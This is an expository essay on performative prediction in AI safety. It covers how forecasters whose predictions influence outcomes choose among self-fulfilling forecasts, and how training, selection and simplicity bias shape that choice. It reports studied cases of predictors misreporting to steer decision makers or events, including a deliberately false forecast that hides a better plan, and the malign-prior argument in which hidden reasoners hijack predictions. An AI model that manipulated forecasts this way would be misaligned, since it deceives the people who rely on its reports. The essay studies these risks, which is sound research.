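The condition also limits the error. The factor that multiplies the slope is never more than about 0.22, so with a slope of at most 0.25 the forecast is off by at most about five percentage points. The paper also tests a version of the squared-error score on 948 randomly generated linear reactions with five possible outcomes. The average straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10. These are toy cases, and real audiences may not react linearly, but the results suggest that substantial errors aren't confined to unusual examples.

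For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues construct scoring rules that keep the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to accurate, provided the slope of f has a known limit. These rules penalize mistakes far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Even when the rules keep the forecast nearly accurate, the predictor favours one end of the range of fixed points.

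### Is predictability a goal about the world?

The 2022 post concludes that such predictors "essentially act like agents", because they try to shape the world. The best-score rule was already goal-directed by the earlier definition. In the credit union case, the predictor also gives up accuracy to make the outcome more certain, which is better evidence of a goal than consistently breaking ties one way.

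Strictly speaking, the predictor's objective is still its score, with predictability as a means to it, but a change in the scoring shows how directly the one leads to the other. Boeken and colleagues propose grading only the forecaster's error and leaving out the difficulty. Suppose the predictor issues one forecast p for n similar banks whose fates are independent once it has done so, and a fraction r of them fail. The penalty is

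(p − r)² − r(1 − r) / (n − 1).

On average this equals the squared gap between the forecast and the true probability, so each of the original bank's three fixed points has an expected penalty of exactly zero. The predictor is still aiming at accuracy, but it no longer has any reason to prefer an easy question. A taste for predictability is therefore not part of wanting to be right. It comes from a part of the score that did no harm as long as forecasters couldn't influence the event. (The repair needs at least two outcomes under the same forecast, so it can't grade a forecast about a single bank. It also leaves the three fixed points tied.)

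The predictor's goal is narrow, since it ranks outcomes by how certain they are, regardless of whether they are good. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives the worst case, citing *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023): dead people are much more predictable than living ones. The 2022 post likewise warns that in the most predictable worlds, people are more likely to be dead or under the control of a misaligned AI.

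The same preference can be harmless. *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes a language model that believes it is predicting its own output, so anything it produces is a valid prediction. If such a model maximized the log score, it could get a perfect score by repeating one word forever, which would be useless but hurt nobody. In the mirrored version of the bank example, the preference for certainty even keeps the bank open.

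A more ordinary harm arises when people use forecasts to make decisions. Hudson recounts an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010), in which a decision maker asks how likely she is to succeed under each of two plans and then picks the one with the higher forecast. The true chances are 0.5 and 0.25. If the predictor reports both honestly, she picks the better plan, and the predictor's expected log score is −0.69. If it instead reports 0.20 for the better plan, she picks the other one, and its expected score rises to −0.56. She then has half the chance of success, and because she never tries the better plan, nobody finds out that the forecast for it was false.

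Hudson's remedy is to ask two predictors and reward each with its own score minus the other's. An easier question raises both scores, so neither predictor gains by steering the person asking towards it.

### From one question to many

The warning about dead people assumes a predictor that gains from making the whole world predictable. A predictor scored on outcomes gains only from making what its score covers more predictable. If the score covers one yes-or-no question about a bank, the predictor gains nothing from making the weather or next month's election easier to forecast, unless that makes the bank's outcome more certain.

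The possible gain from one such question is also small. The entropy can't fall by more than 0.69, and the possible gain shrinks as the outcome approaches certainty. Moving an accurate forecast from 0.95 to 0.99 improves the expected log score by about 0.14, and moving it from 0.99 to 0.999 adds only about 0.05. But the gain never reaches zero, so a predictor that could easily make an outcome more certain would keep doing so.

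A more detailed question increases the most the predictor can gain. If it must forecast a picture made of a million black or white dots, as the predictor in interstice's laboratory might, the entropy can be as high as a million times ln 2, or about 693,000. The predictor could then gain a great deal by making the whole scene in front of the camera predictable, or just as much by making a forecast that persuaded someone to leave the lens cap on.

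The 2022 post suggests that an oracle may have little influence through one yes-or-no prediction, but that its influence may compound over many. The oracle's incentive to use that influence depends on whether it maximizes its score on each question separately or its total score across all of them.

Suppose the predictor will answer questions about a thousand banks like the original one, in turn. A forecast of 0.99 for the first bank would alarm the government into guaranteeing all of them, and each bank's chance of failing would then be 0.01. That forecast would be badly wrong, with an expected log score of −4.56, whereas announcing 0.95 would score −0.20. A predictor that maximizes its score on each question separately would therefore never announce 0.99. But the guarantee would improve the best expected score on each of the other 999 questions by about 0.14, or 142 in total, so a predictor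 that maximizes its total score would announce 0.99 and save the banks. If an equally false forecast could instead raise every later bank's chance of failing to 0.99, the predictor would gain just as much from announcing that one.

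## What training does to the choice

The predictors in the last section maximized their expected scores by assumption. Developers can't give a predictor that aim directly. They run a training procedure that adjusts the predictor in response to its scores, and what it learns depends on whether the procedure gives it credit for changing the outcome.

### Learning from an archive

Suppose developers train the bank forecaster on a fixed archive, such as thirty years of records. Every bank in it had failed or survived before training began, so no forecast made during training can affect the outcome. As Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, explain, such a predictor may learn a good model of the world and learn to report what the model implies, but steering events would earn it nothing. (This kind of training is consequence-invariant, meaning that no adjustment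 depends on the effects of deploying the predictor's answers.)

Once depositors read the forecasts, the outcome depends on what the predictor has learned. If 30% of similar banks in the archive failed and the predictor doesn't account for its readers' reactions, it forecasts 0.30, and the bank's chance of failure is then 0.20. If it does account for them, its forecast must still match its model of the world after the announcement. Treutlein and Hudson treat this as a game between two parts of the predictor, one that fits the forecast to the current belief and one that updates the belief in light of the forecast. They prove that the equilibria of this game are exactly the fixed points, so all three of the bank's self-consistent forecasts are equilibria, whatever their scores.

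### Retraining and small steps

Now suppose the developers publish the forecasts, collect the results and retrain. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this as a repeating cycle in which developers optimize a model and its deployment then shifts the data. In the simplest version, each round uses only the latest results. After a forecast of p_t, banks fail at the rate f(p_t), and training looks for the forecast p with the highest expected score S(p, f(p_t)). The failure rate is already in the data, so p can't change it. Every strictly proper rule therefore gives the same answer:

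p_{t+1} = f(p_t).

This is the repeated re-forecasting described at the start of the bank example. A predictor that starts at 0.40 ends at 0.20, even though a forecast of 0.95 has a better expected score.

Most machine learning makes many small adjustments instead. After each outcome, the procedure works out how the score would have changed if the forecast had been slightly different and the outcome the same, and moves the forecast a little in the better direction. Programmers call this a stop-gradient, because it blocks credit (the "gradient") from flowing through the forecast's influence on the outcome. With squared error, the average step is

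p_{t+1} = p_t + 2η × (f(p_t) − p_t),

where η is a small positive number called the learning rate. The forecast rises if failures are more common than it predicted and falls if they are rarer. Other smooth, strictly proper scores change the size of the step but not its direction, so the starting point again decides where the predictor ends up.

Small steps can also converge where full retraining can't. The forecaster of the traffic jam alternated between 0.1 and 0.9 because f has a slope of −4 at its fixed point, 0.5. With η = 0.05, each step covers a tenth of the distance to f(p). A forecast of 0.45 then moves to 0.475, then to 0.4875, and continues towards 0.5. Treutlein and Hudson show that small enough steps converge near any fixed point where the slope is below 1, however steeply f falls.

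In practice, developers see only whether a bank failed, not how probable its failure was. If each outcome moves the forecast 5% of the way towards 1 (failure) or 0 (survival), one failure moves a forecast of 0.40 to 0.43, across the basin boundary at 0.414. Luck can therefore determine which fixed point a predictor reaches if it starts near the boundary.

### Letting credit flow through the influence

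A fourth procedure removes the stop-gradient and counts the forecast's effect on the bank. With squared error, the forecast then moves in the direction of

2 × (f(p) − p) + f′(p) × (2p − 1).

The new second term pushes the forecast away from 0.5 wherever f is rising, because that makes the outcome more certain. The table shows where each procedure ends for the original bank, assuming small steps and enough data to average out random variation. In the last column, the score includes an extra point whenever the bank survives.

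| Procedure | Start at 0.40 | Start at 0.45 | Start at 0.60 | Start at 0.60, survival bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated retraining | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Small steps, stop-gradient | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Small steps through the influence | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.20 |

The bonus makes no difference to the first two procedures, because they treat whether the bank fails as given while they adjust the forecast. It changes the third procedure's result from near-certain failure to probable survival, because only that procedure responds to the score the predictor gains by influencing the bank. But the third procedure doesn't always find the best score, because it climbs to the nearest peak without comparing it with others. Starting from 0.45, it ends at 0.20, even though the peak at 0.95 is higher.

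Hudson trained small neural networks in this last way. A simulated decision maker chose among eight actions after seeing the network's predictions for each. The network became very accurate about whichever action was chosen. Its accuracy across all eight improved early on but then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. Blocking the gradient afterwards reduced the manipulation, but making two differing predictions compete reduced it faster and further.

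### Why interstice withdrew the argument

interstice's predictor in the AI laboratory was supposed to drift towards whichever self-fulfilling forecast was easier to get right. The notice that now opens *Predictors as Agents* explains why ordinary training wouldn't do this. Suppose a generative model, which forecasts by producing possible futures at random, produces outcome A 70% of the time and outcome B 30% of the time. People act on whatever it produces, and it comes true. The model then finds that the world contains 70% A and 30% B, exactly as it predicted.

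The log score shows why it doesn't matter that B is easier. Let w be the share of A in the data and v the share that training considers giving to A. Let a and b be the model's average log scores on the details of A and B. Its expected score is

w ln v + (1 − w) ln(1 − v) + w × a + (1 − w) × b.

If w is 0.7, the best v is 0.7, whatever a and b are. An easier B raises b, but this adds the same amount to the score for every v. Training can still gradually turn a "crappy model" of A into a better one, but it does not favour producing A less often. If training also gave credit for the effect of v on w, an easier B would pull the mixture towards B. A stop-gradient blocks this credit.

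The calculation assumes that both forecasts always come true. For Alice and Bob, the forecast of denunciation came true 95% of the time and the forecast of support 80% of the time. If the predictor forecasts denunciation at rate w, denunciations happen at rate 0.95w + 0.20(1 − w). The two rates match only at w = 0.8, so retraining would lead the predictor to forecast denunciation four times in five, not every time as interstice first argued. As in Kosoy's model, the failed forecasts cause the shift.

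Chance also moves the mixture. Suppose both forecasts always come true and developers retrain the model each round on 100 new outcomes. If outcome A has a 70% share, that share will typically rise or fall by about 4.6 percentage points in the next round, with no tendency to return to 70%. Eventually one outcome disappears from the data, and the model stops producing it. Without other influences, A has a 70% chance of remaining, no matter how hard it is to predict. According to the notice, the model's learning bias should also give simpler outcomes more weight, which is a different tie-break rule from the score.

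### Predictors that never settle

All this assumes that the predictor reaches a fixed point. Demski, discussing his own story, thinks that most learning algorithms aren't choosing a fixed point, because they don't guarantee one. Logical induction, an idealized method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, is an exception. It searches exhaustively for a fixed point, which takes an enormous amount of computation. Ordinary learning only moves the predictor towards what it should have said last time. Demski compares this to fashion, where announcing a trend may make it last, as happened with neckties in business, or may end it by making it too common.

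Hudson describes a hospital where training never settles on a forecast. The intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it, so no announced forecast is correct. Gradient training pushes the forecast up when it is below the threshold and down when it is above. With small steps and squared error, the forecast spends about five-sevenths of its time below the threshold, and about 70% of these patients die. A predictor that maximized its expected score would forecast exactly 70%, which is just too low to trigger the extra care, and 90% of them would die.

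A predictor may also appear to have reached a fixed point when it hasn't. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies predictors that learn from one group of people and make forecasts about a larger one, such as an app's existing users and all its potential users. In the worst case, the first group makes the predictions come true while the larger population makes them false. The argument's second premise, that a capable predictor seeking accuracy lands on a fixed point, therefore needs to be supported by details of how the predictor is trained.

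### How a preference could still get in

Hudson lists four ways in which a predictor could come to exploit its influence even if developers never deliberately run a gradient through it:

1. The predictor searches over possible forecasts, by design or because it has learned to, and picks the one with the best expected score.
2. Something besides gradient descent selects among predictors, such as economic competition.
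3. A predictor trained only on historical data generalizes badly to a setting where it can influence outcomes.
4. Developers create powerful models by a method that doesn't use gradients.

Learned search combined with bad generalization is worrying. When a predictor is trained on an archive, its forecasts can't influence the outcomes, so "announce what you believe" and "announce whatever will score best" produce identical forecasts, and training doesn't distinguish between them. A predictor that has learned the second rule will start to steer outcomes when people begin to read its forecasts. How likely this is depends on which rule training tends to find, which the stop-gradient results don't settle.

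Competition matters less if no forecaster dominates. In Treutlein and Hudson's model of a market, people act on a weighted average of many traders' forecasts. A trader with a small weight barely affects the outcome, so she does best by being accurate. If every trader is small, the combined forecast is close to a fixed point. But a trader with a large weight has the same incentive to distort her forecast as the predictor that pushed the credit union towards failure.

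### Selecting among many learners

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested the selection pathway. The paper distinguishes between whether an incentive exists and whether a learner responds to it. A news recommender could predict clicks better by driving away readers with unusual tastes, but a learner that never sees the later effects of its choices may behave as if this option didn't exist. The paper calls such an incentive "hidden" and examines which changes to training reveal it.

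The main change was population-based training, which trains several learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of learners from the top 20%. It also randomly changes settings such as the learning rate.

In the simplest experiment, a learner predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero. Predicting zero for both gives the smallest error. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other has no randomness in the next round. The learner can therefore reduce its later error by making a larger one now. In another experiment, a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always gains half a point in the current round and loses a full point in the next. The experimenters set the learner to maximize only the current reward, so it should defect.

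Ordinary learners almost always behaved as intended in both experiments. With population-based training, learners often sacrificed current performance for later gains, especially when the population was large and the procedure replaced learners frequently. The score was the same in both cases, so the selection method caused the difference.

This behavior can also arise without selection. Krueger and colleagues ran Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, without a population, and in 10 of 30 runs the learner mostly cooperated. A learner that repeats its actions usually cooperates just after cooperating, so cooperation looks more rewarding than it is. The result required a particular starting state and one invented memory, without which the learner always defected.

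The paper's remedy, context swapping, rotates learners through separate copies of the environment, so that when one learner makes a sacrifice, another gets the benefits. In the simple experiments, this brought the behaviour close to the level of ordinary learners, although learners in small populations with very frequent replacement still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping also eliminated the Q-learning failures.

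It didn't work in a simulated news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article increases a user's interest in similar ones, and users become more or less loyal depending on what they see. Population-based training with 20 learners made predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. It caused more shift than ordinary training only among learners with accuracy above 60%, and less at lower accuracy. The paper calls the simulation extremely crude, and the shifting tastes were built into it, but the result is still some evidence that more capable learners are better able to exploit such an incentive.

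The gains in these experiments arrive later, whereas a forecaster choosing among fixed points gains at once. Suppose 20 forecasters each advise a different country with a bank like the original one, and their starting forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Stop-gradient training moves about eight of them to 0.20 and the other twelve to 0.95. If developers then replace the four forecasters that have the worst average scores with copies of the best, and do this twice, all 20 will announce 0.95. Selection has restored the best-score rule, although no individual forecaster learned it. Context swapping wouldn't prevent this, because a forecaster gets the better score before it moves to another country.

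Treutlein and Hudson later pointed out that a search over training settings could have the same effect if it scored each learning algorithm by its total error over a whole episode, because it would then select for algorithms that get around the stop-gradient. Hudson's list of pathways cites the 2020 experiments as its example of selection.

### How developers trained forecasters in 2025 and 2026

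Most published work from these years trained language-model forecasters on questions whose answers were already known. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) used 9,800 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The model produced several forecasts for each question and was trained to favor those closer to the outcome. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues rewarded a model directly with the Brier score (squared error) on 10,000 Polymarket questions, and later added 100,000 synthetic ones. They call their training online, by which they mean that the model saw each past question once, in chronological order.

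Forecasting models are trained on past events partly because, as *OpenForecaster* explains, waiting for future ones would delay useful feedback by weeks. *OpenForecaster* uses events that happened after the model's own training data ends. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) generates questions about such events from old news reports, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2026) gives models dated Wikipedia revisions or news summaries to work from. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) trains an agent to search for evidence on 2,113 resolved questions, with market prices hidden from it. Other people's forecasts may have influenced the outcomes, but the model's own forecasts came too late to do so.

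Many forecasters in use haven't even had this training. According to Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, the most successful method in forecasting tournaments had been to give a general-purpose model relevant information. As far as Mantic knew, nobody had trained those models specifically to forecast.

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does use live questions. Each evening the system collects and stores forecasts of events due to be settled the next day, then calculates Brier rewards when the answers arrive. Three small models improved over eight days of training on 500 questions a day. One sample question is about the highest temperature in Dallas, which a forecast can't change. Others are about politics and prices, which a widely read forecast might affect.

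Live training of this kind does not automatically include a stop-gradient. Han and colleagues use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each question and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Treutlein and Hudson warn that such "policy gradient" methods can optimize a forecast's influence, because they reinforce any forecast that scores well, even if it does so by affecting the outcome.

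The effect of training on the choice depends heavily on how the scores are compared. *FutureWorld* scores four forecasts against the same outcome. Suppose a model makes two forecasts for the original bank, 0.20 and 0.95, and someone publishes one at random. Whichever one is published, its squared error is lower than the other's by 0.5625 on average. The advantage is the same in either case because an outcome that is easier to predict helps both forecasts equally, so that benefit cancels out in the comparison.

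Standard GRPO also divides by the spread of the scores, so with two forecasts all that matters is which was closer. The 0.95 forecast is closer whenever the bank fails, which happens 57.5% of the time on average, so training would favour 0.95. Turtel and colleagues found a related problem on past questions. With the division, 39.3% of their model's forecasts were in the bottom or top tenth of the scale, compared with 7.9% without it.

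*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists feedback between deployed forecasts and their outcomes among the problems for future work to solve. If a developer trained on published forecasts and graded each one against a separate bank, the forecasts would lose the protection of a shared outcome. Training would then favour a forecast of 0.95, even without the division by spread.

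## Simplicity as a tie-breaker

Stop-gradient training doesn't reward a predictor for choosing the self-fulfilling forecast that is easier to get right. However, interstice's note on *Predictors as Agents* suggests that the predictor may lean towards the simpler one anyway. Examples alone never determine what a learner should do with a new case. Someone who continues 2, 4, 6 with 8 relies on an assumption, because infinitely many rules fit the first three numbers. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) uses the term "inductive bias" for the assumptions that let a learning algorithm generalize from limited examples. One such bias is simplicity bias: modern neural networks tend toward simple functions, even before training.

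### A head start of ten bits

A simplicity prior makes this preference exact. A hypothesis whose shortest description takes L bits starts with a weight of 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves its weight. If a forecast of 0.95 for the bank had a description 10 bits shorter than a forecast of 0.20, it would start with 2^10 = 1,024 times the weight.

Evidence normally corrects a head start like this. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest total description of a dataset. On average, the learner picks the model p that minimizes

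L(p) + N × D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits it takes to describe the model, N is the number of examples, and D(p) is the number of bits per example that the model wastes because its probabilities are wrong. With few examples, the first term dominates and simple models win. With many, accuracy matters more.

If nobody reads the forecasts and 20% of banks fail, a model that predicts 0.95 uses about 2.75 extra bits per bank and, on average, loses its 10-bit head start after four banks. If depositors do read the forecasts, the predictor starts by announcing a figure very close to 0.95, and about 95% of the banks fail. Now the model that predicts 0.20 uses about 1.9 extra bits per bank. The 0.95 model's head start grows, because the data support whichever forecast the bias favored at the start.

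### Three kinds of simplicity

A forecast can be simple as a text, it can describe a simple world, or a simple program can produce it. A forecast that is simple in one of these ways may not be simple in the others. Suppose a predictor lists which of a street market's 100 pitches will be occupied on Saturday, the traders read the list before they set out, and only three possible lists would come true.

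| Forecast | Length of the text | Shortest program | What happens on Saturday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten scattered pitches | 10 numbers | Stores all 10 numbers | Ten traders sell different goods and haggle over every price |
| All the even-numbered pitches | 50 numbers | Prints the even numbers up to 100 | Fifty traders sell different goods and haggle over every price |
| Twenty other scattered pitches | 20 numbers | Stores all 20 numbers | One company sells the same umbrella at the same price on every pitch |

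The list of ten pitches is the simplest text, the even-numbered list has the simplest program, and the list of twenty leads to the simplest day. A learner could announce any of the three, depending on which kind of simplicity it favours.

A simple world can also be unpredictable. A fair coin toss is easy to describe but hard to forecast, so a predictor that maximizes its score would avoid it, while one that prefers simple worlds might not.

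The length of a program depends on the programming language. In a language with a ready-made command for the ten scattered pitches, that list would have the shortest program. Changing the language can change description lengths only by a limited number of bits, but the limit can easily be more than 10. Program length also ignores running time. Schmidhuber (2002) objected that the standard measure gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute, which doesn't match our intuitive idea of simplicity. He proposed a measure based on the fastest way of computing the data.

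A trained predictor answers many questions, so the relevant program is the one that produces all its answers. "Say 0.20 for every bank" is shorter than the same rule with an exception for one bank. Breaking ties by simplicity would therefore tend to give a bank the same forecast as other banks, whether that is 0.20 or 0.95.

### What neural networks prefer

Most research on simplicity bias examines the functions that networks compute, so its notion of simplicity is closest to the simplicity of a program. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) studies networks on parity problems, where the task is to tell whether the number of ones among certain inputs is odd or even. It cites a 2025 claim that networks have a built-in Occam's razor, meaning a strong bias towards functions with short descriptions. It also cites earlier evidence that networks in ordinary training learn a roughly linear function first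 and more complex ones later.

Researchers haven't settled on how to measure this bias. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) points out that description length is a general measure but is hard to calculate for a neural network. It proposes approximating the network's function with polynomials and measuring how nonlinear the function is.

Marty and colleagues tested their theory by training networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than five. The digit's colour was a simple but unreliable clue, while its shape was more complex but more reliable. The images also had watermarks, which were useful only to a network that memorized many patterns. With more data, the networks moved from simpler clues to more complex ones in the order the theory predicts.

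The closest evidence on forecasters comes from *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), which discusses large general-purpose models for forecasting series of measurements. It reports that larger networks often show the bias toward simplicity, although even small ones can express complicated functions. It also says that researchers have not fully explained this bias.

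None of this evidence concerns forecasts that influence outcomes. The theory of Marty and colleagues assumes a fixed source of data, which a self-fulfilling forecast lacks. Networks would plausibly tend towards simpler fixed points, but these studies don't test that.

### A small bias over many rounds

A bias too weak to matter in one round of training could still matter over hundreds. In the earlier example of two self-fulfilling outcomes, retraining left the shares at 70% A and 30% B on average. Now suppose that B is slightly simpler, and that each round of retraining therefore multiplies its odds by 1.01. After t rounds,

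odds of B = (0.30 / 0.70) × 1.01^t.

B's share is about 54% after 100 rounds, 76% after 200 and 98% after 500.

The 1% figure is invented, and the result also requires plenty of data in each round. With only 100 new outcomes per round, the bias moves B's share by about 0.2 percentage points, far less than chance does. Which outcome survives is then largely random, and B survives about 52% of the time, compared with 30% without the bias. With 10,000 outcomes per round, B almost always survives.

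The result also depends on how the bias works. Suppose in each round the learner adds ten imaginary outcomes, eight of them B, to the 100 real ones. B's share then rises from 30% to 80% and stops, because at 80% the real outcomes have the same share of B as the imaginary ones. This is closer to interstice's revised view, in which training converges to a mixture and doesn't eliminate the less simple fixed points.

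Whether this drift counts as optimization depends on the definition. It meets Flint's definition, because in the first version B's share moves towards 100% from any starting point above zero, and rises again if something pushes it back. But the process never searches through possible futures or compares a world full of A with a world full of B. The drift would continue unchanged if B became disastrous while its description stayed just as short, so it is not goal-directed by Kenton and colleagues' test. A predictor that worked out where each forecast would lead and then picked the simplest world would be different, because its choice would change if the forecasts' effects changed.

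*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) suggests another way to recognize intention, which is to check whether a system reliably produces an outcome that undirected behaviour would almost never produce. B's rise is weak evidence of intention by this standard, since B already had a 30% share.

Their paper is about harms that require many coordinated errors. A similar calculation applies to tie-breaks. If a harmful plan needed 20 of them to go a particular way, and each were an independent coin toss, the plan would succeed about once in a million times. A simplicity bias undermines this reassurance, because one short rule could settle all 20 questions together. Bengio and colleagues allow for such effects with the bound

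P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss, before training favours some predictors over others. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this fraction. If R were one in a million and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a thousand.

They argue that C is likely to be small because their training never rewards a predictor for its effects on the world, so any link between what training favours and what is dangerous would be accidental. The argument is reasonable, but nobody has measured C for a real network. They also rule out training on the results of the predictor's own published answers, which would prevent the drift towards B but would not remove a bias that was there from the start.

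### A prior over one's own predictions

*Conditioning Predictive Models* considers a language model that was trained only on historical text and now makes predictions that people will act on. Because its predictions never influenced that text, training favored neither taking their influence into account nor ignoring it.

If the model does reason about its influence, it faces a regress, since it has to predict a world that depends on its prediction. *Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests that the model might end the regress by starting with a prior over its own predictions, by working through only a few steps of prediction and reaction, or both. In the bank example, a model that starts at 0.50 and stops after one step announces 0.575, which isn't self-consistent. The paper describes this approach as not necessarily dangerous, but worrying because nobody knows how the model would choose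 the prior.

According to the paper, a model that solves for a fixed point directly is a greater concern. Even without a simplicity prior, such a model would probably favour a fixed point that is "both stable and likely", much as the best-score rule would.

Simplicity might also affect whether the model considers its influence at all. A "consequence-blind" predictor would never take the effects of its predictions into account. A prediction can affect its own outcome through the people who read it or through other AI systems that anticipate it, and it can affect later predictions by changing which questions people ask. A fully consequence-blind predictor would have to disregard all these routes. According to the paper, it is therefore unclear whether realistic training would favour consequence-blindness, even though it sounds like the simpler design.

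### Reasoners inside a simple hypothesis

One strange argument about simplicity concerns Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that no real computer can carry out in full. It predicts with a weighted mixture of every computer program that could have produced the data so far. Shorter programs get more weight, as in a simplicity prior, and this weighting is called the "universal prior".

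Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that reasoners inside some of these programs could influence the predictions. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* summarizes the idea, which has five steps:

1. A short program can simulate a whole universe. The rules of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off, are very simple but produce very rich patterns.
2. Some of these universes eventually contain reasoners with preferences, although the programs never mention them.
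3. The reasoners discover that their physics amounts to a short program, and realize that someone elsewhere may be using such programs to make predictions.
4. They control some feature of their universe that a program could read as output, and make it match the data that the other person sees. Their universe then gains weight as an explanation of the data.
5. When an important decision depends on the next prediction, they change the output to influence it.

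*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* gives an example of such a decision. People ask the predictor what someone in a sealed room will say after thinking for a year, so that they can act on the answer now.

The correct hypothesis doesn't necessarily outweigh one with an extra civilization in it, because the correct hypothesis is long too. It must specify one particular sensor on one particular planet as well as the laws of physics. The reasoners' program can leave out the sensor, because the reasoners look for important predictions themselves. If this made their program five bits shorter than the correct hypothesis, it would have 32 times the weight. In the comments on *response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano adds that the reasoners needn't be very committed to the project. If they attempted it with only 1% probability, the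 effect would be the same as making their program about 7 bits longer.

Such reasoners could influence predictions even about events with only one self-consistent forecast, but their hypothesis would lose weight if a prediction proved false. They could choose between 0.20 and 0.95 for the bank without this penalty, because either forecast would come true. The predictor itself would have only a preference for short programs, and the goals would belong to the reasoners.

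A critic in the same comment thread objects that the reasoners can't know which feature of their universe the program reads as output. In the critic's example, a program has 80 output instructions, each of which could be any of three kinds. That gives 3^80 possibilities, so guessing correctly would take about 127 bits, however intelligent the reasoners were. Christiano replies that a program that reads one ordinary camera also needs a very special output rule, and that a civilization could control many possible outputs at once, for example by arranging star-sized clumps of matter or building a quadrillion cameras. The disagreement remains unresolved in the thread.

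Another objection, from the discussion *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, is that the reasoners would need to understand the universal prior well enough to control it, using far less computing power than running the prior takes. One reply in that discussion is that such gaps are common, since different algorithms for the same problem often differ greatly in efficiency.

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* is by a former sceptic who no longer thinks the argument is obviously flawed. Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that it is running on a computer inside the universe it predicts, so it would assign a low probability to its data coming from a robot on an inhabited planet rather than from, say, a dust cloud. Hypotheses that include reasoners who care about decision makers would explain such data with little added complexity.

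But the post lists many requirements. The reasoners' universe has to be simple and produce intelligent life fairly early, and the reasoners need enormous computing power and a strong interest in influencing other universes. Their hypothesis also loses probability as time passes without an intervention, though the post quotes a reply by Wei Dai that they could keep restarting their simulations to avoid this. The author guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

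A commenter on that post proposes limiting the length and running time of the programs, and argues that a limit on total prediction error would still hold. Another replies that a program could still predict well for years and then make a false prediction at a decisive moment. If the limit on total error were 100 bits, a program that gave a probability of 0.001 to something that then happened would use up only about 10 of them.

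A limit on running time would exclude most simulated universes, including an exact simulation of ours. The argument therefore applies much less directly to neural networks, which have limited computing power. *Conditioning Predictive Models* still describes some risk if a network learns a very general search for explanations of its data, because the search would include the hypothesis that the data come from a simulation. The network wouldn't have to run the simulation, only to predict what the people running it would do next.

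## Forecasting systems like oneself

Events sometimes depend on what a predictor itself, or a similar system, will say. Suppose a bank's depositors have announced that they will consult a predictor tomorrow. If a manager asks it today whether the bank will fail, it has to predict what it will tell the depositors, which depends on whether it thinks the bank will fail. *Conditioning Predictive Models* identifies predictions about other AI systems as a particular source of danger, and a model may make them without its users realizing. If one of those systems is malign, a predictor that does its best to imitate it can't be trusted either.

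### A hall of mirrors

The most direct way to find out what a program will output is to run it. But if the predictor runs a copy of itself, the copy has to make the same prediction, so it runs another copy, and so on. John_Maxwell compared this to a hall of mirrors. A naively written predictor would never produce an answer, which makes it useless but not obviously dangerous.

Maxwell later considered a predictor that underestimates its own computing power. It simulates a weaker version of itself, which simulates a still weaker one, until one version runs out of resources and crashes. The version just above it works out what would happen if the predictor crashed without answering. Each higher version works out what would happen if the predictor gave the answer from the version below, so each layer carries out one round of re-forecasting.

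Suppose a crash of the predictor would unsettle the original bank's depositors enough to give the bank a 0.45 chance of failing. The layers then output 0.45, 0.48, 0.54, 0.65, 0.86 and 0.95, so a predictor with six or more working layers announces 0.95. If depositors would ignore a crash, the bank's chance of failing is 0.20 and every layer outputs 0.20. How people would react to a crash therefore acts as the tie-break rule, although nobody chose it for that purpose.

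### Oracles that can answer questions about themselves

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, showed that the regress doesn't rule out consistent answers. Their oracle is an imaginary device that programs can consult. Each query consists of a program M and a number p, and the oracle answers whether M will output 1 with a probability above p. M may also consult the oracle, even about itself. The oracle must answer "yes" if the probability is above p and "no" if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random, with any odds.

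This freedom avoids a version of the liar paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 0.5, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". The oracle would be wrong if it always answered "yes" or always answered "no". But if it answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.5, so the oracle may give either answer.

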